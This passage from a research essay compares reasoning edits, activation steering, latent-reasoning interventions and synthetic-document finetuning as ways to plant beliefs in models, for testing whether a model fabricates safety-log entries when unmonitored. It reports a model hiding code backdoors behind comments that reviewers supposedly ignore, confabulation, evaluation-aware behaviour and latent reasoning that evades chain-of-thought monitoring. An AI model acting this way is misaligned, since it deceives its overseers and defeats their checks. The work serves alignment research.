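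Models can also do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that GPT-5.5, without a chain of thought, correctly answers about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes. For frontier models, that length has doubled about once a year since 2019. Models mostly have to do longer reasoning in text, which a researcher can edit.

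Neuralese would remove this limit. "Neuralese" is an informal name for what papers call latent reasoning, which a model carries from step to step in vectors of numbers instead of words.

### A model that skips the words

The best-known design is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. An ordinary model computes the probabilities for its next token from a vector at its top layer, called the last hidden state $h_t$. It then looks up a fixed vector $e(x_{t+1})$ for the chosen token and feeds it into the bottom layer, so only the choice of token passes from the top of the network back to the bottom.

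Coconut feeds the whole vector back instead. If $u_{t+1}$ is the next input, then

$$u_{t+1}=\begin{cases}e(x_{t+1}),\quad x_{t+1}\sim\operatorname{softmax}(Wh_t) & \text{in words}\\[2pt] h_t & \text{in vectors}\end{cases}$$

where $W$ converts the hidden state into a score for every token. One marker switches the model into vectors and another switches it back. In most of the experiments, the model returned to words after a fixed number of vectors, usually six.

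Reasoning in vectors is attractive because words are a bottleneck. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that an ordinary model has to compress a thought thousands of numbers long into text and then unpack it again.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small older model, on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or two vectors, then the first two steps, and so on until none were left. They trained the model to produce vectors that helped predict the text after them, without requiring the vectors to resemble the sentences they replaced. The third vector therefore needn't correspond to the third sentence of a written solution.

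On grade-school maths problems, Coconut answered 34.1% correctly, compared with 42.9% for a model trained to write its reasoning and 16.5% for one trained to answer immediately. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, Coconut scored 97.0% and the model with written reasoning scored 77.5%. In one puzzle, the researchers made Coconut switch to words after one vector and measured how likely it was to name each category. The most likely category had a probability of only 0.33. When Coconut switched after two vectors instead, a category on a different branch of the puzzle had a probability of 0.87. They conclude that one vector can hold several possible next steps at once. If so, one of the warehouse model's vectors could give some weight to Dana checking the report and some to nobody checking it, and a researcher couldn't simply swap one claim for the other.

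### Is this in use?

Little is publicly known about latent reasoning in deployed models. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), a Slashdot repost of a TechCrunch article, calls the technique "recurrent depth".

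That name usually refers to running some of a model's layers several times before it produces the next token. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats this layer reuse as a separate category. If Astra works this way, it could still write a chain of thought that OpenAI's staff could edit. But more of the reasoning would happen between words, so an edit might have less effect than on an older model.

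The text of a chain of thought may matter less even without a design like Coconut. Pachocki and others at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architectural changes improve how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, as does making the underlying model better at predicting text.

### What the researcher can still change

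Suppose the warehouse model reads the log and Dana's email, reasons in six vectors, and writes the entry for the 14th. The researcher has no sentence about Dana to replace. She could insert "Nobody will check this against the log" after the last vector, but the vectors may already determine what the model writes in the entry.

She can still rewrite Dana's email, as with any other model, because this one also reads its prompt in words.

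The researcher can also edit any reasoning the model still writes in words. Because Coconut's training replaced the written steps one at a time, it can switch to words early and write out the remaining steps. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested this with each number of vectors from zero to six. The researcher could switch the warehouse model to words after two vectors and edit a sentence in the steps it then writes. However, switching early changes how the model reasons even before she edits anything. On ProsQA, for example, Coconut became more accurate as it used more vectors. A model trained only to reason in vectors might not be able to write out the remaining steps.

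That leaves the vectors themselves.

### Finding the direction of a belief

The researcher can read "Dana will check this" and write its opposite. To do the same to a vector, she first has to find out how the model represents the belief. The usual method is activation steering. As Cox and colleagues did for yes-or-no answers, she can subtract one average activation from another, here using prompts that differ in whether anyone will check:

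$$v=\mu_{\text{nobody checks}}-\mu_{\text{somebody checks}},\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The difficulty is that $v$ contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. Those in which nobody checks may also describe careless workplaces, or contain more negative words. For small edits, the change in the log-odds of making up the entry is roughly

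$$\alpha\,g\cdot v=\alpha\,g\cdot v_{\text{belief}}+\alpha\,g\cdot v_{\text{rest}}$$

where $g$ measures how sensitive the behaviour is to each direction. The researcher observes only the sum. Suppose the belief adds 0.5 to the log-odds and the rest adds 2.5. The rate of made-up entries would rise from 2% to 29%, although the belief alone would have raised it to only about 3%.

She therefore needs more controls than she would when editing a sentence. She should add random vectors of the same length, and a vector computed from careless and careful workplaces where somebody does check. As with an edited sentence, she should also confirm that the belief has changed and that unrelated beliefs haven't.

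An experiment in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) shows why the random vectors are necessary. The researchers took the activations at one token of a model's written solution to a maths problem and put them into a run in which they had told the same model to answer directly. For more than 99% of problems, at least one such transplant produced the right answer, compared with 8.7% and 19.8% for the two models when they answered directly without a transplant. But the researchers tried every token of the solution at about half of the layers, so each problem had many chances to succeed. When they replaced the successful transplants with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still produced the right answer. Some transplants also led the model to write out its reasoning despite the instruction, so they may have done little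 more than prompt it to work through the problem, rather than supply a particular fact.

Steering has nevertheless changed behaviour in ways that have been hard to achieve with text edits. Hua and colleagues built the model that uses type hints when it thinks it is being evaluated. When they steered it towards deployment, it acted as if it were deployed even when the prompt contained a cue it had been trained to treat as a sure sign of a test. Adding a vector to the activations can also change how a belief about being evaluated affects behaviour, even when the reasoning no longer mentions the evaluation.

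The vector came from the original model, before any training on type hints, so it can't contain the learned link between evaluations and type hints. It could still contain something broader, such as a preference for informal writing, which would also make type hints less common.

### A request the user never made

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, got a stronger effect by copying activations from another prompt. In one example, Ou recorded a model's activations at the last few tokens, across a range of layers, while it read "Write a haiku about a quark". Ou then subtracted a component that wasn't specific to the topic and added the rest at the same positions while the model read a request for a haiku about a cellphone. The model reasoned and answered without further intervention.

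Ou tested six open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on eight pairs of topics each. When asked to repeat the request word for word, the models named the injected topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. In the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 99% of the poems were about the injected topic. The injected topic's words were far less likely to appear when the activations came from a mismatched topic, so the effect depended on the vector's content.

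Warning the model by stating the true topic in the prompt hardly helped. Only 3% of the poems were then about that topic alone, and another 5% covered both the true and injected topics. One model, asked for a haiku about a quark and injected with "antibiotic", reasoned that the user had first asked about quarks and then corrected themselves, though the user had made no correction. Psychologists call a sincere but false explanation confabulation. Of the chains of thought that this model wrote after a warning, 29% invented a story about the user, and the rest asserted the injected topic.

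Ou also wrote the wrong topic into the prompt as ordinary text, and the model then followed the warning. This comparison matters for belief editing because the model has to weigh a written claim that nobody will check against Dana's email. A vector might override the email even when a sentence does not.

It is less certain that Ou changed a belief. The copied activations come from just before a model writes about quarks, so they probably contain a plan to write about quarks as well as a record of the request. The wrong quotations support Ou's interpretation, since copying a request shouldn't depend on what the model plans to write. But a model strongly inclined to write "quark" might also write it when copying the request.

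Ordinary steering with a difference of averages didn't reproduce the effect. Weak vectors left the poem on the true topic, and vectors strong enough to change the topic mostly made the text degenerate into repetition. Hua and colleagues may have succeeded with a simpler vector because they only had to shift the model between two behaviours it already had, while Ou had to replace one specific topic with another.

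All these models reasoned in words after the edit, so Ou could read how they took up the injected topic and explained away the warning. But the warehouse model reasons in six vectors, so the researcher would see only what it entered for the 14th.

### Editing the latent steps themselves

A few groups have intervened directly on latent reasoning, almost always in small models and on maths, logic or general-knowledge questions. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained several versions of GPT-2 and then removed their latent steps at test time. CODI is a second design, which trains a model's vectors to match the activations of a model that writes its reasoning. These are the percentages of correct answers:

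| Model | Logic, with latent steps | Logic, without | Maths, with latent steps | Maths, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Fixed placeholders, no feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On the logic puzzles, Coconut hardly needed the vectors meant for its reasoning. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports the same result for Coconut and CODI on other logic questions.

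Oddly, the version in the second row did better at maths without its vectors. Yet when Aswal and colleagues ran it on one problem with the vectors from another, its output moved strongly towards the other problem's answer. The vectors were therefore influencing the model, so removing a latent step doesn't show how much the step matters while it is present.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped reasoning between exam questions in four larger models. Swapping written reasoning changed 53 to 75% of the answers, compared with 8 to 23% for Coconut's vectors. But they had used a logic dataset to train the models to reason, so the models may never have learned to store much information about exam questions in the vectors.

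The effects of changing a single vector are also hard to trace. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set each of six vectors to zero, one at a time. In several models this changed 10 to 20% or more of the maths answers, but usually less than 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. Changing a written step mainly affected the next step, whereas changing a vector often skipped the steps in between and affected a much later one. A researcher who edits the second vector therefore can't count on seeing the effect in the third.

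Zeroing a vector deletes information without adding any. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made small, targeted edits to an early vector, which changed 21.5 to 24.1% of answers. They interpret this as evidence that the vectors are steerable steps of reasoning. However, they chose the edits to make the correct answer more likely, which is closer to giving the model the answer than to changing a premise. The edits also changed about twice as many answers as removing all the vectors did (10.7%), so they may exploit a sensitivity that plays little part in the model's normal reasoning. Moving a whole sequence of vectors from one problem to another changed only 2.5% of answers.

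A researcher would have to locate a premise before editing it. This has worked for numbers in simple maths. *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, by Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, found that a CODI model stores the two intermediate results of a three-step problem in the third and fifth of its six vectors. *Scratchpad Thinking* places stored numbers in CODI's even-numbered steps, which would be the same vectors if the count starts at zero. Both studies also intervened on the vectors, which is important because finding a number in a vector doesn't prove that the model uses it. Aswal and colleagues could read intermediate results even from models that had no latent reasoning.

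The nearest thing to a belief edit is another experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They gave models harmful requests and changed the activations at the latent steps so that a simple classifier no longer labelled the request as malicious. The models then complied in at most 9.6% of cases. The same kind of change at the tokens of a written chain of thought worked in 12 to 58% of cases. But Coconut had only five latent steps, and a written chain of thought usually has many more tokens, so the two edits weren't the same size. No published experiment seems to have changed a latent-reasoning model's belief about something like oversight and then measured how the model acted.

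Anthropic's tool suggests one way to edit a latent step. According to The Decoder, one half of the tool turns a vector into an English description and the other half turns a description back into a vector. A researcher could train such a tool on the warehouse model, change "Dana will check" to "nobody will check" in the step's description, and replace the original vector with one built from the edited description. The new vector would lack anything the description left out, so as a control she would also try a vector rebuilt from the unedited description. If that alone changed the entry for the 14th, she couldn't attribute the result to the belief.

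## How does the cost compare with finetuning the belief into the model?

Finetuning changes a model's weights, so in principle it can give the warehouse model a new belief whether that model reasons in words or in vectors. The researcher has to pay for a large set of documents and a training run before the first test, but afterwards she can run the model as often as she likes without editing each run. Which method is cheaper therefore depends on how many tests she plans to run with the same belief.

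### From a claim to a trained model

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for finetuning a belief into a model. A researcher might, for example, want a model to believe that nobody compares warehouse safety reports with the logs.

1. She writes a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. It might explain that inspectors stopped asking for logs years ago and that companies then cut the staff who used to read them.
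2. A language model extracts the key facts from this description. For each fact, it lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as trade magazines, training manuals and forum posts.
3. The language model turns each kind into more specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea.
4. It revises every document, taking out placeholders such as "[Name here]" and any statement of the true fact.
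5. The researcher trains the model under test on the documents as if they were more of the text it originally learned from.
6. She tests whether the model now believes the claim.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues usually trained for one pass over 40,000 documents, though some runs used as few as 10,000 or as many as 80,000. More documents produced stronger belief in every model they tried. They first reported that revising the documents made a drastic difference, but then found that, because of a bug, the language model had written the drafts without seeing the description of the false world. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly, so a researcher on a small budget might skip it.

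The tests of belief were two kinds of multiple-choice question, open questions, and a stricter test in which the model sees both the true and the false description and has to say which is more likely. The results didn't always agree. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem, but it chose the real law as more likely when it saw both descriptions.

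A model can also pass these tests by pretending to hold the belief. In an informal replication, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four when given a system prompt to pretend that honey spoils quickly.

### How deep does the belief go?

Slocum and colleagues designed harder tests, which cover generality, robustness and internal representation. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. The claims ranged from plausible news events to the inverse cube law. For comparison, they tried their best system prompt for each claim, and AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights that store a fact.

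Prompting and finetuning both produced beliefs that generalized well. For instance, a model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F accounted for the extra heat when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit mostly failed to generalize, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the others.

Finetuned models were much harder to talk out of a claim than prompted ones. When Slocum and colleagues told a finetuned model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, its belief fell only slightly. The finetuned models also mostly kept their beliefs through a four-turn debate, and often tried to persuade the model arguing against them. Longer reasoning didn't help a finetuned Qwen3-32B recover the truth either, at least up to about 1,200 tokens. If it settled on the true or the false version early in its reasoning, it rarely switched. This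 is mildly encouraging for inserting a claim near the start of the reasoning, although this model wrote its early reasoning itself.

Slocum and colleagues trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, to test how the model internally represents implanted claims. Probes trained on ordinary facts classified most implanted claims as true, whether the claims came from a prompt or from finetuning. Stricter probes, trained with implanted claims among the examples, identified most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A successful probe might be detecting something odd about synthetic text, so its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim.

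Finetuning failed most often on claims that contradict basic knowledge. Models tended to stop asserting these claims under scrutiny, and the probes could be used to distinguish them from real knowledge. A claim about how companies handle safety reports is much more plausible than a new law of gravity, so finetuning should have a good chance of implanting it.

Slocum and colleagues didn't test edited reasoning, and no published study seems to have compared it with document finetuning on the same claims. A researcher could insert "Cakes bake at 450°F" into a model's reasoning while it writes code for a smart oven, record how often the code uses that temperature, and then challenge the model about the claim. In this test, an edit would probably perform much like a prompt.

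A belief doesn't always have to be deeply held to affect a model's behaviour. Wang, Griffin and colleagues told a model to hide backdoors in code, and finetuned it on documents saying that human reviewers ignore any code that follows certain comments. The model sometimes added those comments, although it nearly always recognised the claim as false in the strictest test. Putting the claim in the system prompt also worked, so the finetuning was unnecessary in this case.

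### How many tests before finetuning is cheaper?

Let $F$ be the cost of making the finetuned model, $c$ the cost of running one test with the belief in place, and $e$ the extra cost per test of the edit and its controls. For $N$ tests, finetuning costs $F+Nc$ and editing costs $N(c+e)$. The two are equal when

$$N=\frac{F}{e}$$

This rough estimate of $F$ uses 40,000 documents and 40,000 web pages, as in the experiments above. The lengths and prices are assumptions, and the prices are round numbers rather than any company's actual rates. An average of 500 tokens per document is plausible, since Sutradhar and Roger asked for documents of 110, 280 or 520 words in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026).

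| Item | Tokens | Assumed price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing each document twice, as a draft and a revision | 40 million | $5 | $200 |
| Reading 2,000 tokens of background each time | 160 million | $1 | $160 |
| Training on the documents and web pages | 40 million | $3 | $120 |

The total is $480. The cost of every item is proportional to the number of documents, so 10,000 documents would cost $120 and 80,000 would cost $960.

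For $e$, suppose that one test consists of $n=200$ runs per arm in a single scenario. The main extra expense of editing is the control arm. Suppose also that each turn adds $g=1{,}000$ tokens to the transcript, all written by the model, and that the researcher has to insert her sentence again on each of $T$ turns. After every insertion, the model must read the whole transcript again before it can continue. If $p_w$ and $p_r$ are the prices of a token written and a token read, then

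$$e=n\,g\,T\left[p_w+\tfrac{3}{2}(T+1)\,p_r\right]$$

The first term is the control arm's writing. The second covers reading the growing transcript three times per turn: once in the ordinary running of the control arm, and once more after the insertion in each of the two arms. Many systems can store their computations for text that a model has already read, which makes rereading cheaper. At an assumed $1 per million tokens written and $0.20 per million read, or $0.02 with storage, the results are:

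| Turns | $e$ | Break-even | $e$ with storage | Break-even with storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.32 | 1,500 tests | $0.21 | 2,300 tests |
| 10 | $8.60 | 56 tests | $2.66 | 180 tests |
| 50 | $163 | 3 tests | $25.30 | 19 tests |

A researcher is unlikely ever to run enough tests to justify finetuning for a question that the model answers in one turn, but finetuning could pay for itself within a few tests of an agent that works for fifty turns. Reinsertion is only part of the reason. The control arm is also expensive, so $e$ without storage would still be about $61 even if a single insertion at the start lasted for all fifty turns.

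This comparison is somewhat unfair to editing because it leaves out the control that finetuning should also have. The obvious control is a second model trained on documents about an unrelated claim, which doubles the setup cost to $960. Both methods then need a control arm, so $e$ includes only the extra reading after each insertion. Without storage, the break-even point rises from 1,500 to 12,000 tests for one turn, and from 3 to about 9 tests for fifty turns.

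The researcher's time may matter more than these costs. Suppose she is paid $60 an hour, needs two eight-hour days to set up the finetuning, and spends ten minutes per test writing sentences that fit the reasoning. With a single finetuned model and one-turn tests, $F$ becomes $1,440 and $e$ becomes $10.32, so the break-even point is about 140 tests instead of 1,500. She could save time by having a language model write the sentences.

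Finetuning could also cost much less than $480. Wang, Griffin and colleagues found that, on their strictest test, a million tokens of reworded copies of the description worked about as well as a million tokens of documents. Training on a million tokens would cost roughly $15 at the assumed prices. But Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents helped a model apply a claim in new situations, so a belief trained in with reworded copies might not affect the behaviour she wants to study.

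### Testing many beliefs

The break-even point applies to each belief separately. A researcher who isn't sure what keeps the warehouse model honest might want to try twenty beliefs, and with the usual method she would have to finetune twenty models.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to finetune a single model that would work for any belief. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in a special tag before each document. A researcher can then fill the tag with a claim that wasn't in the training data and use the model as a normal chatbot. Sutradhar and Roger counted a response as a success only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new claims, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. Training on 100 claims raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

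Those runs used 100 documents per claim, so the model that reached 65% needed only 10,000 documents, the same number Sutradhar and Roger used to implant a single claim in the ordinary way. They trained their main model on about 497,000 documents covering 1,025 claims, which is about as many documents as 50 ordinary models would need. A model like that therefore takes fewer documents than ordinary finetuning once you want to test more than about 50 beliefs, or fewer beliefs if a smaller training set is good enough.

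When a user pushes back, the resulting beliefs are weaker than those from ordinary finetuning. Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model by rewarding it for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. This raised its scores, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention where the claim came from.

More importantly for the warehouse researcher, the tag has shown no clear advantage for beliefs about the model's own situation. Sutradhar and Roger used it to change whether a model thought it was being evaluated in scenarios where it could act against its company. In these first experiments, the tag didn't clearly do better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt or rewriting the scenario. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that small models often go along with whatever a system prompt states, which would leave little for the tag to improve on. A larger model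 might be harder to convince with a prompt, but the tag might also work less well on it.

### What each method changes

| | Editing the reasoning | Synthetic document finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Setup time | Minutes per belief, once the software works | Probably a day or more per belief |
| Access needed | Permission to write in the reasoning section | The weights, or a finetuning service |
| Persistence | One run at most, and sometimes only a few sentences | Every run, unless later training removes it |
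| Side effects | Can disrupt a run, but leaves the weights alone | Can change unrelated behaviour |
| Reach into unwritten reasoning | Only through what the model writes or does next | Yes, in principle |

Finetuning can work on some closed models whose reasoning outsiders can't edit. Wang, Griffin and colleagues finetuned several GPT models through OpenAI's service. The service accepted only conversations, so they presented each document as the model's reply to the message "DOCTAG". GPT-4o-mini became much less capable, which they think was probably due to this awkward format. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B lost almost no capability.

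Implanted beliefs also survive some further training. They didn't weaken when Wang, Griffin and colleagues went on to train their models on maths solutions. But evidence in the prompt can weaken them. A system prompt with the true description lowered belief on most of the tests, and on one of the multiple-choice tests the models switched to the true answer. Finetuning is therefore better suited to general facts than to what one person will do on a particular day. After training on thousands of documents saying that nobody checks safety reports, the warehouse model might still read Dana's email and conclude that her company is an exception.

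Finetuning's side effects make it harder to attribute a change in behaviour to the belief. Slocum and colleagues mixed web pages into the training data and put a marker before each document because the model otherwise brought up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as the "Ondari River". Models finetuned on a single claim in the ordinary way became worse at telling real things from invented ones, even though their scores on standard benchmarks didn't change. A model that has become less sure what is real might treat the warehouse differently for that reason alone. An edit avoids this problem because the researcher is still testing the original model.

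The main advantage of finetuning is that the weights affect every step of a model's computation, so an implanted belief can influence an action even if the model never writes it down. The models trained on documents about evaluations, which often behaved more safely even in responses that never mentioned a test, may be an example. (Activation steering can also influence unwritten reasoning, and it needs no training run.)

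### EditCoT

Researchers in knowledge editing try to update what a model knows without retraining it from scratch. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes EditCoT, a system that does this by rewriting the model's reasoning.

In their example, the question is which continent Sérgio Mendes's style of music comes from. The model reasons that he plays bossa nova, that bossa nova was created in Brazil, and that Brazil is in South America. The update is that bossa nova was created in the German Empire.

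1. The model answers the question, then writes out reasoning that leads to its answer.
2. The software uses each step of the reasoning to search a store of updated facts. The model judges whether a fact it finds contradicts the reasoning, supports it or has nothing to do with it.
3. If there is a contradiction, a second model, called the editor, rewrites the reasoning. Here it replaces Brazil with the German Empire and South America with Europe.
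4. The software searches again with the new reasoning, until it finds no more contradictions or reaches a limit.
5. The original model reads the final version and answers "Europe".

To train the editor, Wang, Su and colleagues had a model reason about 14,810 questions with help from Wikipedia. Starting from each step, the model then redid the rest of the reasoning without that help, and they kept the cases in which both the step and the final answer changed. This left 459 examples for Llama 3 8B and 316 for Qwen2.5 14B. They trained each editor for one pass on 80% of its examples, which takes very little compute. Finding the examples probably took most of the compute. If we assume four attempts per question and 150 tokens per attempt, the model wrote about 9 million tokens, compared with 40 million for the synthetic documents above. An editor also works for any number of facts. If making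 it takes $F_{\text{editor}}$ of compute, the break-even point for a single belief becomes $(F-F_{\text{editor}})/e$.

On questions that take several steps and depend on updated facts, Llama 3 8B scored 35.4% with EditCoT and 11.2% after ordinary finetuning. A method that builds a graph of related facts scored higher than EditCoT on Llama, at 54.1%, but lower on Qwen2.5 14B, at 26.9% compared with 34.2%. Training the editor improved accuracy. On a sample of 300 questions, both models scored 40.3% with the trained editor, but when the original model did the rewriting, Llama scored 29.7% and Qwen 26.7%.

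EditCoT takes more computation and memory to run than inserting a single sentence. It needed 3.65 rounds per question on average, and its second model takes up extra GPU memory. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) criticises this overhead and also objects that EditCoT depends on large-scale training. The second objection is hard to reconcile with EditCoT's training set of a few hundred examples. The paper's own system uses one model for everything but trains it on about 3,000 existing examples and 10,000 generated ones.

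EditCoT's finetuning baseline didn't use synthetic documents, so a comparison between edited reasoning and document finetuning is still missing. EditCoT is also a poor test of belief. It tells the model to pay attention to the edited reasoning, so the model may be following that instruction without accepting the claim. The editor also rewrites everything that depends on the old fact. In the warehouse case, it could replace "I'll leave the 14th blank" with a decision to write "pass", and the researcher would be measuring the editor's decision instead of the model's. To use an editor like this, she would need to keep only the changed belief and let the model write the rest.

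### The dispute over deceiving models

Finetuning and editing both deliberately give a model false information. After Wang, Griffin and colleagues published their finetuning method, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that misleading models this way sets up an adversarial relationship, makes them more paranoid and distressed, and produces brittle beliefs. He compared the finetuned models to Soviet party members who learned propaganda from *Pravda* and repeated it when appropriate, perhaps without believing it.

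Sam Marks, who had proposed the project, replied that the first two concerns apply to widely deployed models but not to research. He thought companies could address most of the problem by telling a deployed model that some of its training documents were false, without saying which. He compared this to a virology lecturer announcing on the first day that the course contains some false information, to hinder any student who wants to build a weapon. Marks considered brittleness an open question, but noted that models answered according to the implanted beliefs even when told about the technique and asked what was actually true.

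Kulveit doubted that research can be kept separate from deployment, because researchers often make their experiments look like real use. A model that learns to expect deception in one may then expect it in the other. He also argued that a model has special reason to trust what it learns through finetuning, unlike its original training data, which mixes truth and error. Announcing that developers sometimes lie through finetuning could then make the model distrust everything it learns that way. Marks said he was quite uncertain about this. He noted that researchers already tell models many false things in tests, but he hoped to keep some way of making credible statements to deployed models, for example to offer them deals.

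The separation has since become harder to maintain. Anthropic now uses the same kind of training to align Claude, with synthetic documents that reflect the constitution it wrote for the model. These documents needn't contain anything false, but the training might work less well if Claude came to expect lies in such documents.

Kulveit's point about brittleness applies even more strongly to edited reasoning, since only the surrounding text supports an inserted sentence. His point about trusted channels may also apply more strongly, because a model normally has good reason to treat its chain of thought as its own. But an edit affects only a few hundred runs and doesn't change the weights. It could damage trust mainly through publication, if later models learn from papers like these that researchers rewrite models' reasoning.

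Telling a finetuned model that it has learned something false barely weakens the belief, so researchers can be fairly open with it and still run their experiment. But warning Claude Opus 4.5 about inserted text made it much more likely to resist that text, so a researcher who edits reasoning would have to wait until the end of each run to tell the model. The disclosure wouldn't carry over to the next run, because it isn't stored in the weights.
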